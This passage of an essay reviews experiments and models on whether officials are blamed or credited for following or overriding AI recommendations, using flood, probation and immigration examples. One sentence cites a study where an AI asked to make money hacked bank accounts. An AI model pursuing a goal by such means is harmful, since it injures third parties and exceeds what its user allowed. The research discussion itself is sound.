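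In all four experiments, participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Outside observers gave the human about 65 points with an AI teammate and between 51 and 55 with a human one. The gap was similar for serious harm, such as falsifying clients' financial information, and for a filing error that made another team work overtime. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although they could have helped themselves by blaming the AI.

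Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as confined to the role its makers and users gave it, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the gap. The researchers found no support for two rival explanations, that working with AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think AI lacks a mind.

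There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the experiments, and all four concerned a bank. The slider also made participants take responsibility from one party to give it to the other, so it measured how they divided responsibility, not how much they assigned in total. That difference can change the result. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* studied how people assign blame when an AI seems to have a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants tended to blame the company involved less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Ozer and colleagues used separate ratings, which is probably why their respondents could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge less.

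Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human teammate, and no one in their stories overrode a recommendation. Their results imply that a minister who followed a bad recommendation from an AI would get less relief from blame than one who followed a bad one from a hydrologist. They don't show whether the minister would have done better or worse by overriding either.

### Being able to intervene

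How much blame people get seems to depend heavily on whether they could have stopped the machine. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with 780 participants in total, about a hospital patient who dies after an AI triage tool classifies them wrongly. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible when the tool needed the nurse's authorisation and when the nurse was only supposed to step in if necessary. When the nurse had no part in the decision once the tool was running, the responsibility they assigned to the nurse fell by more than 1.39 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect in the probation studies.

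The second experiment varied how well the hospital had designed its system of control. Poor design made participants hold the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but it did not make them hold the nurse less responsible. An official who approves a recommendation from a badly designed system may therefore still be blamed, even if the official's superiors are blamed too.

Officials may be blamed for an AI's mistake even if their power to intervene was purely theoretical. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with self-driving cars and other machines. People blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human had the option of taking control, even when there was no time to use it. In the game that DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban ran, players who let a clock run out got lighter fines. A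 minister who arranges to be in a meeting when the eight o'clock bus deadline passes might not get the same leniency, because the public would know the minister had a veto.

IPIC caseworkers are in a similar position, since they can reject any recommendation. The friction in the tool might excuse them a little if the public knew about it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse when a procedure constrains the human or when the AI has broad delegated authority, but they didn't test this.

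### When machines do absorb blame

Some experiments have found that using machines can deflect blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's payment. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's payment by up to €4.

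After a failure, choosers who had relied on the algorithm received on average about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. Those who had delegated to a human received only about 10 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is thin, since the result for the algorithm was only just significant and the reported tests don't directly compare the two gains. These participants also handed the task over completely, like the nurse who was out of the loop, while an official who receives a recommendation still has to decide.

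Studies of governments disagree. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision than when humans had decided. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found no such reduction in blame when public bodies discriminated through an algorithm. These respondents held a public body more responsible if it had built the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had.

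The difference might come from the country, the kind of error or the questions. Both studies asked about public organisations rather than a named official who had accepted or rejected advice, so neither measures the override penalty. But the Chinese result covers AI-assisted decisions, so it is the clearest evidence against the claim that AI never protects anyone in government.

People may also blame an AI heavily when it chooses the harmful means itself. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. A minister who had approved a flood plan could hardly claim to be as surprised as that user, but a minister whose agentic system took an unauthorised step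 might.

### Paying to punish

Most of these studies asked people for opinions, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* let people spend their own points to punish decision-makers. The decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by GPT-4 or a person. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points on punishing each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

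Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice, 4.34 punishing those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 punishing those who had defied generous advice. Whether the advice came from the AI or a person made no detectable difference.

This result favours Surden's side, because following advice reduced punishment and defying it increased punishment. The effects were very small, though. The type of advice accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in punishment, and the gap between following and defying was 1.78 points, which cost a decision-maker about 21 pence. The gap is less trivial in relative terms, since decision-makers who defied the advice lost about 40% more on average than those who followed it.

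Some of that gap probably reflects motive. A person who reads an appeal to be generous and still keeps everything looks greedier than one who was told to keep it, whereas a judge who rejects an algorithm's advice may simply disagree about the risk. The decision-makers who gave to charity are a better comparison, since greed can't explain their choice. Evaluators used about half a point more to punish those who had given against selfish advice than those who had followed generous advice. That difference may be a penalty for defiance itself, but it is too small to justify leaving a town in the path of a flood.

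### Why officials might defer anyway

Someone who shares Surden's worry can accept most of this evidence and still expect officials to defer to the AI. Officials choose before anyone blames them, so they act on the blame they expect, whatever surveys find. Ozer and colleagues cite a *New Yorker* story in which a school therapist said he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. Kentucky bail records also suggest that judges lean toward an algorithm's recommendations, and one proposed explanation is that they expect less blame when they follow them.

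A mistaken fear of being blamed for an override could last a long time, because an official who always follows the system never learns how the public would have reacted. Participants in the German experiment seem to have made the opposite mistake about how they would be judged. They did not delegate to machines significantly more often than to people, even though they could have expected more lenient treatment for doing so.

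The survey respondents may also be the wrong audience. A caseworker answers to a manager, and a minister answers to journalists and perhaps to an inquiry that has the whole file. These people might give a rejected recommendation more weight than a respondent who has just read a short story about a judge. If inspectors and senior officials trust experts more than the average American does, the results of Study 2 suggest they would also judge overrides more harshly, but nobody has tested this on them. Courts ask different questions, which researchers have studied with mock jurors.

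A professional audience could also be harder on officials who follow the AI. Investigators who found the engineer's call in the minister's phone records would ask why the minister had ignored it, and the Chief Inspector of Constabulary sharply criticised the use of AI in the West Midlands.

According to this reply, the problem lies with officials or their managers rather than with voters. If officials overestimate how much the public will punish an override, a ministry could show them the evidence. If managers are the ones who punish overrides, it could change how it reviews decisions, for instance by asking caseworkers to justify accepting recommendations as well as rejecting them.

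## The case that officials gain by departing from the AI

Suppose the minister evacuates the town against the system's advice, and the levee breaks at three in the morning. About 100 people are alive because the minister believed an engineer over the software, and the minister can take credit for that for the rest of a career. If the system had recommended evacuation and the minister had agreed, just as many people would be alive, but the minister would get less credit because anyone in the job could have approved the same advice.

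On the third view, this difference gives officials a reason to depart from AI advice. Following a good adviser shows no ability, but an official who overrides it and turns out to be right seems to have known something it didn't. Even officials with no special knowledge have this reason, because they too would like to appear to have inside information, such as a call from an engineer.

This motive is credit claiming. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew listed it as one of three things members of Congress do to win re-election. Following an AI makes it harder for officials to claim credit.

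Leaders often take credit for their staff's work. In Glazer and Segendorff's (2001) model of how they do this, the public sees how well an organisation performs but can't separate the leader's contribution from a subordinate's. A recorded AI recommendation makes the two easier to separate. A minister could present a hydrologist's private suggestion as their own idea, but if reporters can read what the system advised, the minister's surest way to prove a contribution is to have disagreed with it. If the cabinet keeps its AI advice secret, ministers can still take credit for it.

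Claiming credit may not win many votes. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, studied what members of Congress told constituents on Facebook, on Twitter and in email newsletters from 2009 to 2022. Members who claimed more credit were more effective lawmakers, and in survey experiments people tended to believe such claims and to think better of whoever made them. But claiming more credit was not associated with higher approval among actual constituents, and the data were extensive enough to rule out even a small advantage. This is probably because hardly any constituents see the claims. Simas and colleagues estimate that between 1% and 5% subscribe to their representative's newsletter or follow them on social media.

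Most overrides aren't dramatic. News of a dramatic rescue would reach more people than a newsletter, but a caseworker who rightly rejects an IPIC recommendation has no public to tell. The audience that matters to most officials is probably a manager, or a prime minister choosing the next cabinet. Simas and colleagues similarly suggest that members of Congress may claim credit mainly to impress colleagues, interest groups and the media.

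### Contradicting advisers to look able

In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), the economist Gilat Levy analysed how officials decide when they are "careerist", meaning that they want observers to think them able. The model is about advice in general and doesn't mention AI. An official must choose between options without knowing for certain which is right. The official has some private information about the answer, and abler officials have more accurate information. Officials know how able they are. Observers don't know this, but they know what the adviser recommended or what general opinion favours.

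An official who contradicts the AI's advice gains standing, because they presumably have information strong enough to outweigh it, and able officials are more likely to have such information. Observers learn little when an official follows the advice, since an able official who agrees with it and a weak one with nothing better to go on would both do the same.

Suppose an official's private information exactly balances the advice, so that both options look equally good. An official who cared only about the result could choose either, but a careerist would contradict the adviser because that looks better. The careerist would do the same with slightly weaker private information, accepting a slightly lower chance of being right in order to gain standing. Levy calls this anti-herding, which means departing from advice or received opinion more often than the evidence warrants in order to look able.

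Observers who understand this will give officials less credit each time they contradict advice, but they can't sensibly give none. If contradicting advice earned no credit, only officials with strong information would do it, so doing it would again be a sign of ability.

Levy also found that some officials won't consult advisers at all, even when advice is free. Asking for advice suggests that an official's own information might not be enough, so deciding alone can make the official look confident. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor seems to remove this option because it assesses every item that comes before the Cabinet, so a minister who wants to look independent has to disagree with it. In Levy's model, even advisers who care only about the result distort their recommendations, because they expect the official to contradict them too often.

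Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts reached a related conclusion about public opinion in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). In their model, a president knows more than voters about which policy will work, and voters want to re-elect well-informed presidents. The president sometimes panders by choosing the popular policy despite evidence against it. But the president may also show what the researchers call "fake leadership", choosing an unpopular policy despite evidence that the popular one is better, in order to look well informed. Which of these the president does depends partly on how likely voters are to learn the results before the election.

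### An example with numbers

The following example is much simpler than Levy's model. An official chooses between two options, one of which is right. Half of officials are able and always know the right answer, and the rest know nothing. The AI is right with probability *q*, and everyone can see its recommendation. Able officials follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Observers assume that officials who know nothing follow the AI, which is the best those officials can do for the public. An official's reputation is the probability observers assign to the official being able, so everyone starts at 0.5.

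Suppose first that observers never learn which option was right. Since they believe only able officials override, an official who overrides gets a reputation of 1. An official who follows the AI gets *q*/(1 + *q*), which is less than 0.5 because all of the officials who know nothing follow the AI, but only a share *q* of the able ones do. Overriding therefore always gives an official a better reputation, however accurate the AI is.

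Now suppose observers do learn the right answer. An official who knows nothing and bluffs by overriding the AI will be right with probability 1 − *q*. If the override is right, the official's reputation rises to 1. If it is wrong, the official's reputation falls to 0, because able officials never make mistakes. The expected reputation from bluffing is therefore 1 − *q*. If the same official follows the AI and it is right, the official's reputation stays at 0.5, since able officials would have followed it too. If the AI is wrong, the official's reputation falls to 0, because an able official would have overridden it. The expected reputation from following is therefore *q*/2. Bluffing gives the higher expected reputation when 1 − *q* is greater than *q*/2, or when *q* is below two thirds.

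| How often the AI is right | Outcomes hidden: override | Outcomes hidden: follow | Outcomes seen: bluffing override | Outcomes seen: follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

When people can see outcomes, a more accurate AI weakens the incentive to bluff, and one that is right more than two thirds of the time removes it. When outcomes stay hidden, some bluffing continues even after observers realize it is happening. Officials who know nothing would keep bluffing until they overrode the AI as often as able officials do, and observers could then no longer learn anything from an override. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would override it at random one time in ten, which would lower the accuracy of their decisions from 90% to 82%.

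In some official decisions, such as the bail decisions in Surden's scenario, people can see the outcome of only one of the options. They can see what a defendant does after release, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge who wanted to look independent of the software without being proved wrong would therefore do best to override it by jailing defendants it recommends releasing.

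### When able officials make mistakes

The two-thirds threshold depends on the assumption that able officials are never wrong, so that a failed override proves the official was bluffing. But real experts make mistakes, so an official whose bluff fails might still pass for an able one who made a mistake.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner 2024) models how a worker who forecasts with help from an algorithm can gain reputation by overriding it. The manager sees both forecasts and later learns what happened. High-skill workers are more accurate than the algorithm, low-skill workers are less accurate than it but better than chance, and workers know their own skill. Without the algorithm, workers can report their forecasts honestly, because accuracy is the only way to impress the manager. With it, low-skill workers should drop their own forecast whenever it differs from the algorithm's.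 But if they all did, only high-skill workers would ever override, and an override would prove high skill even when it turned out wrong. Every worker would then want to override. In the only stable outcome where forecasts still reveal something about skill, low-skill workers override some of the time.

The damage can be large when the algorithm is only slightly better than the people using it. In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, and the final forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, less often than the algorithm alone.

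Low-skill workers override a better algorithm less often. If the algorithm were right 85% of the time and high-skill workers 95%, with low-skill workers still at 55%, Weitzner's equations would imply that low-skill workers override it in about 22% of disagreements. Forecasts would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 90% if everyone used the algorithm well. Raising the algorithm's accuracy to 90% would cut the overrides to about 17% of disagreements. Bluffing gets riskier as the algorithm improves, and high-skill workers disagree with it less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill. But low-skill workers never stop overriding the algorithm as long as high-skill workers are more accurate than it is.

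One remedy would be to show the recommendation only to the worker, so that the manager couldn't compare it with the worker's decision. Weitzner doubts this is practical, since whoever maintains the algorithm will want to see its output. In government, hiding the recommendation from managers would also deprive an inquiry of the record it needs.

Departing from advice is a poor way to earn a reputation when the official is guarding against a rare event. In the case of the minister by the river, the levee will probably hold, so a minister who evacuates for good reasons will usually look just like one who is bluffing. The minister can take credit for saving people only if the levee fails.

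### How good the AI adviser is

Professional forecasters and the best AI systems are now about equally good at predicting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares them in FutureEval. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 a year before that. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

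The result covers every question in the comparison, so it doesn't measure accuracy on politics alone. The scores also aren't percentages of correct answers, and they don't give a value for *q*. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, de Neufville thought that AI forecasters had come close.

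This matters because Weitzner's argument depends on some people being better than the algorithm. Few ministers forecast as well as the professionals Metaculus recruits. If a minister and a system of this quality have the same information and disagree, observers have little reason to think the minister's forecast is better. But a ministry may not have a system this good. A team of all 274 bots in the comparison scored about 12 points per question below the professionals.

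An official can still look competent by having information the system lacks, as the minister does after the engineer's call. Officials can also override a recommendation because they disagree about which deaths to risk, and better forecasting doesn't discourage that. Outcomes can't show who was right about the value of a life, so these overrides resemble the case in which outcomes stay hidden. As AI forecasts improve, I expect ministers who want to look independent to object less often to the system's facts and more often to its priorities.

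### Reputations to make and reputations to protect

An older intuition suggests the opposite. In *The General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes wrote of professional investors that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". If following the AI is conventional, a minister who shares this belief will follow its recommendation and leave the town where it is.

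Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, shows how a sensible person might come to act this way. In the model, an expert can give simple or more specific advice. Specific advice is more accurate on average, but it also gives evidence of whether the expert is competent, which the expert doesn't know either. Suppose the expert has a 50% chance of being competent, and that specific advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and 50% of the time from an incompetent one. If the specific advice proves right, the estimated chance of competence rises to 64%. If it proves wrong, the estimate falls to 17%.

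An expert who keeps the job as long as the estimate stays at 50% or above gains nothing when it rises. The expert is certain to keep the job after giving simple advice, but loses it 30% of the time after giving specific advice. If the job is valuable enough, the expert will give simple advice, even though it is right only 50% of the time and specific advice would be right 70% of the time. Following an AI could protect an official's job in the same way, because it reveals so little about the official. Officials who are certain to keep or lose their jobs whatever happens don't have this reason to follow the AI.

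Levy and Keynes may therefore both be right, about different officials. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a model in which experts with better reputations need stronger evidence before they recommend the risky option. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole found a similar pattern over a single career. The managers in their model want to look like quick learners, so newcomers exaggerate their own information and make bold changes. Later they become reluctant to respond to new information, because changing course would suggest that they had been wrong.

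A new minister would then have the most to gain from an early, visible override. An established minister would tend to stick with past practice, which usually means following the system if the minister has always done so. But a minister who kept residents at home during the last three floods might reject a recommendation to evacuate for the same reason. The strength of these incentives also depends on whether a failed override brings more blame than a successful one brings credit.

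### When others can see who relies on AI

The best evidence that people depart from AI advice to protect their image comes from two experiments by the economist David Almog. In the larger one, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Workers chose a category and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

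A human resources specialist would score the workers, and the scores would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

Workers whose reliance was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others. On images where the AI disagreed with them, the rates were 56% and 64%. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, or a little over one extra mistake in 50 images. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors. When Almog randomly cancelled enough switches by the workers with private records to match the lower rate, those workers' accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

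Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a compliment for their public profile. In one group, 11.9% chose a compliment about confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% in a second group, who expected the profile to show whether they had used the AI more than average. The instructions may have encouraged this choice by reminding the second group that heavy reliance on the AI could worry future employers. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record did not change how they used the AI.

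The fear had some basis. Almog had 93 returning workers rate others' records, and paid them more if the people they rated highly did well. The raters gave about one point more for each percentage point of accuracy, but took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. By that standard, relying less on the AI would have raised the ratings of workers in the main experiment by about 1.5 points on average, but the accuracy they lost by doing so would have lowered them by 2.7.

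Career prospects may not be the whole explanation either. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 2025) paid 220 people for accuracy at the same kind of task, then told each of them their bonus in a short video call. Half knew that the call would also compare their use of the AI with the average. That half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others (about 10%), and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower (3.3%). They had no job or money to gain by looking independent, so the prospect of embarrassment seems to have been enough to make them use the AI less.

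Of the officials discussed so far, IPIC caseworkers are the most like Almog's workers. They make many small decisions with a recommendation on the screen, and managers can run reports on what they do. Ministers make fewer decisions, in front of a larger audience, and their mistakes can kill people. Nobody in either experiment risked blame for harming anyone, so we can't tell from the results whether people facing that risk would still want to look independent. Even in the experiments, the effect of that wish was modest, since workers with visible records still took the AI's answer in most disagreements.

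The order of events probably strengthened the effect. Almog's workers committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, so following the AI meant visibly abandoning their own judgment. A caseworker who reads the recommendation first has no earlier answer to abandon. Almog's workers also had to change their answer to follow the AI and could override it by keeping their answer, whereas in IPIC accepting is the easier option.

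## Whether accepting a recommendation counts as an omission

An official can override a recommendation by doing nothing, just as Almog's workers could override the AI by keeping their own answers. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that an AI flagged also departs from its advice without acting. So an override isn't always what psychologists call a commission, meaning an act rather than an omission.

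The longer argument for deferring assumes that departing from a recommendation looks like acting. The table below separates the two, using the example of the minister by the river. It assumes that the same number of people die in every case, on the road if the minister evacuates and in the flood if the minister doesn't.

| The system's advice | What the minister does | If people blame acts more | If people blame overrides more |
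|---|---|---|---|
| Don't evacuate | Follows it by leaving people at home | Less blame | Less blame |
| Don't evacuate | Overrides it by evacuating | More blame | More blame |
| Evacuate | Follows it by evacuating | More blame | Less blame |
| Evacuate | Overrides it by leaving people at home | Less blame | More blame |

When the system advises against evacuating, both ideas predict more blame for the minister who overrides it, so this case can't show which idea is right. When the system advises evacuating, the two ideas make opposite predictions. A public that dislikes harmful acts would put more blame on the minister who followed the advice, because that minister's order put people on the road.

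Suppose acting adds *a* points of blame, overriding adds *d* points, and a minister who does both gets both. Overriding advice to stay then brings *a* + *d* more points than following it, while for advice to leave the difference is *d* − *a*. If *a* were 10 and *d* were 4, the minister would get 14 more points by overriding advice to stay, but 6 fewer by overriding advice to leave. Officials who feared omission bias would therefore lean toward doing nothing, whatever the system recommended, whereas officials who feared a penalty for overriding would follow the recommendation, even if it was to send the buses.

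The probation study by Ozer and colleagues bears only on *d*, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The judge granted probation in every version, so any dislike of acts cancelled out when the versions were compared.

### Doing nothing and keeping things as they are

Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs. The two usually favour the same choice, because keeping things as they are seldom requires anyone to act. Baron and Ritov's 1992 experiments separated the two biases. Participants who were told that keeping the status quo required action, and that doing nothing would change it, favoured the change. When both options required action, participants showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that took no action. However, Maurice Schweitzer did find a preference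 for the status quo when neither option was an omission, so both biases probably exist.

One of the 1992 scenarios is quite close to AI advice. As Feldman and colleagues describe it, an investment manager decides whether to move a client's money to another company and asks the client only whether they object. Participants attributed the most regret to a client who lost money after objecting to a switch, and the next most to one who lost money after allowing it. The client who objected had kept the old investment, so a dislike of change can't explain the extra regret. But objecting is both an act and an override, and the scenario doesn't show which of these increased the regret.

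Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments varied the status quo separately from the choice between acting and doing nothing. In one, 63 students imagined being a US official who could recommend a change in trade policy. In one example, unemployment in an industry was 7% and would rise to 9% with the change and 8% without it, so doing nothing would not keep things as they were. The students rated how advisable each option was and how they would feel about the result.

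When an option led to the worse of the two unemployment rates, 53% of participants tended to rate doing nothing above an act with the same result, and 25% did the reverse. When it led to the better rate, 55% favoured acting and 30% favoured doing nothing. Whether both rates were better or worse than the current one made no detectable difference. Separately, participants rated options modestly higher if they kept unemployment where it was, by about 7 points for advisability on a scale from -100 to 100.

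A later experiment in the same paper compared a default with a forced choice. Its 89 participants imagined that they, or a patient of theirs, took a drug for high cholesterol. In some versions, they had to choose between staying on that drug and switching to a new one. In others, the pharmacy would keep supplying the old drug unless somebody asked for a change. With automatic renewal, 44% tended to rate doing nothing above switching when both led to the same result, and 22% did the reverse. When participants had to choose, the split was 30% to 25%, too close to show a preference. Baron and Ritov don't report directly testing the difference between the two splits, but the pattern suggests that people favor an option more because it continues by itself than because it is familiar. Omission bias may therefore give little advantage to an AI recommendation to leave things alone if the minister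 has to choose either way.

### Norm theory and the inaction effect

In 1986 Kahneman and Miller proposed norm theory, which can explain why acts often seem worse than omissions without treating acts as special. The more easily people can imagine a better alternative to a bad outcome, the more strongly they react to it. They find it easier to replace something unusual with something usual than the other way round. In one experiment, participants read about a Mr Jones who died in a car crash after either leaving work early or taking an unusual route home. They were then asked how his family would finish the thought "If only". Of those who mentioned the time or the route, more than 80% changed whichever had been unusual back to normal.

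Regret follows a similar pattern. Of 92 people, 82% thought that a driver who crashed on a road he took only for a change of scenery would be more upset than one who crashed on his regular route. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports that experiments like this one replicated with 684 participants.

Kahneman and Miller applied the theory to two investors who miss out on the same $1,200. One had switched into the worse shares, and the other already held them and decided not to switch. Of 138 people, 92% expected the one who switched to feel more regret. Feldman and colleagues report that this "action effect" has held up in several recent replications, but they point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be the normal choice.

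Accepting a recommendation often doesn't count as an omission. *Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) found that people who didn't know the results judged even trivial acts more favourably than not doing them. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) showed that inaction can also seem abnormal after something has gone wrong. In the study, 165 Dutch students read about two football coaches, one who fielded three new players and one who kept the same team. Both teams lost 3–0. When both had won their previous match, 50 of 55 students expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. When both had lost it 4–0, 37 of 55 expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret.

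In another of their experiments, participants rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat on a scale from 1 to 7, a measure closer to blame. After a loss in the previous match, the coach who changed nothing averaged 5.2 and the coach who made changes averaged 3.2. After a win, the averages were 2.9 and 4.6, respectively. When participants knew nothing about the previous match, both coaches averaged 4.0, so there was no sign of omission bias.

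The earlier loss also had to be informative. When two amateur teams had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 participants expected more regret from the coach who then changed nothing. Participants split almost evenly when the teams had lost to professionals, which is weak evidence of whether an amateur team needs changing.

An AI warning could work like an informative defeat because it gives the minister a reason to act. If the minister ignores the warning and the town floods, people will ask why nobody did anything. A warning from a system people consider unreliable should have less effect, just as the loss to professionals had less effect. Past floods could matter more than the warning or the system's reliability. If people drowned last spring after the minister kept them at home, keeping them at home again might look abnormal even if the system recommends it. Zeelenberg and colleagues also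 expect people to blame those whose job is to act, such as firefighters, more for failing to act than for acting unsuccessfully. They didn't test this, but a minister for civil protection has that kind of job.

Most of this evidence concerns regret, and the person expected to feel more regret can be the one who is blamed less. Kahneman and Miller described two drivers who each gave a lift to a hitchhiker and were robbed by him. One almost never picked up hitchhikers, and the other often did. Of 138 people, 88% expected the first driver to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise the second more. A minister who overrides the system every month might therefore feel little regret when an override fails, yet face harsher criticism than a colleague who did it once. The minister's habit won't make overriding seem normal to onlookers who consider following the system sensible.

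### Does convention matter more than action?

Norm theory suggests a way to repair the argument for deferring. People may blame overrides for departing from what a sensible official normally does, whether or not an override is an act. The closest test of this idea, which did not involve AI, is *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Prentice and Koehler, 2003). In it, 211 students acting as jurors considered a malpractice case about a cancer patient who died. Her doctor had either switched her treatment or left it unchanged, and she ended up with either a conventional or an unconventional one. In every version, three experts testified that the other treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life.

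Switching made almost no difference. When the doctor had switched treatments, 58% of jurors found negligence, compared with 56% when the doctor had left the treatment alone. Convention mattered more:

| Jurors who found the doctor negligent | Unconventional treatment | Conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched to it | 68% | 48% |
| Doctor left the patient on it | 62% | 50% |

The jurors then deliberated in groups of three to six. Of the juries that reached a usable verdict, 76% found against the doctor after unconventional treatment and 50% after conventional treatment. In a second experiment, 92 people judged a financial adviser whose client's $1 million portfolio had fallen to $300,000. On a scale from 1 to 7, they held the adviser more responsible when the shares were unconventional (4.7) than conventional (3.7). Whether the adviser had bought the shares or kept them made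 no detectable difference.

If following an AI counts as conventional, these results are evidence of a penalty for overriding it, even when overriding means doing nothing. But they don't rule out omission bias, because the malpractice experiment had only about 100 jurors on each side of the comparison and could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between acting and not acting. Jurors who hear that a treatment is conventional can also infer that many doctors trust it, which is a fair reason to think better of whoever chose it. An AI recommendation gives onlookers a similar reason only if they trust the system.

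Baron and Ritov (2004) disputed the conclusion in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. Their data showed omission bias and a small normality bias, but the normality bias could not explain the omission bias. They concluded that people mainly distinguish between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly. Some participants favoured action, but Baron and Ritov argue that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority show it. On their account, deaths in an evacuation would count heavily against the minister, even if the system had recommended leaving, because the order to leave led to them, whereas the river killed the people who stayed.

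The two sides may have reached different answers partly because negligence is an unusual kind of blame. A juror deciding whether a doctor took reasonable care will naturally ask what other doctors do. An official inquiry would probably ask something similar about a minister, so convention may matter more to an inquiry than to the families of people who died on the road.

### When following looks normal

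The repaired argument works only if people know what the system recommended and regard following it as normal. If a cabinet keeps its AI advice secret, the public can't see an override as a departure from anything, though colleagues who read the advice still can. Once the advice leaks, people also know which option the minister turned down, which makes it easy to think "If only the minister had chosen that."

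The public may also consider it normal for an official to decide independently, which would explain why respondents in the probation study did not, on average, assign extra blame for overriding the algorithm. Respondents with the highest trust in experts did assign extra blame, which fits the repaired argument because they are the most likely to think that a judge should normally listen to an expert system.

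Sometimes the advice itself is abnormal. Suppose the system recommends evacuating the town over a 1% risk, and no minister has ever ordered an evacuation for so small a risk. The minister would have to break with either past practice or the advice. Which choice looked worse would depend on how much people trusted the system and how attached they were to the old practice.

The penalty could also grow over the years, even if the advice got no better, because more officials came to follow it routinely.

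### Vetoes and signatures

Following a recommendation can be an act or an omission, depending on the procedure. Suppose the system recommends evacuating. If the buses can't leave without the minister's signature, the minister follows the advice by signing the order and overrides it by leaving the order unsigned. If the buses leave at eight unless the minister stops them, the minister follows the advice by doing nothing and overrides it with a veto. With the invented figures used earlier, overriding would reduce the minister's blame by 6 points under the signature rule and increase it by 14 under the veto rule.

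That calculation assumes that people judge how the minister responds to the recommendation. They might instead judge the effect on the town, where a veto leaves everyone where they were. The investment scenario gives some reason to think the response matters. The client who objected kept the same investment, much as a minister who vetoed the recommendation would keep the residents at home, and still drew the most regret.

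Saying nothing protects officials less from blame when there is proof that their silence was deliberate. Feldman and colleagues describe research by DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban in which people judged harmful omissions as severely as harmful acts when there was clear evidence of wrongdoing. A log showing that the minister opened the recommendation at 7:40 and closed it again could be such evidence. Software that makes officials click "accept" or "reject", as the Home Office's IPIC tool does, removes the option of saying nothing.

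If blame depends more on convention than on action, replacing a required signature with a right to veto should change blame mainly by changing what people think is normal. It might well do that, since people tend to read a default as a sign of what its designers favour. A government that wanted officials to feel free to disagree could keep requiring a signature and publish how often officials disagree, so that overrides looked like an ordinary part of the job.

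### An experiment to separate acts from overrides

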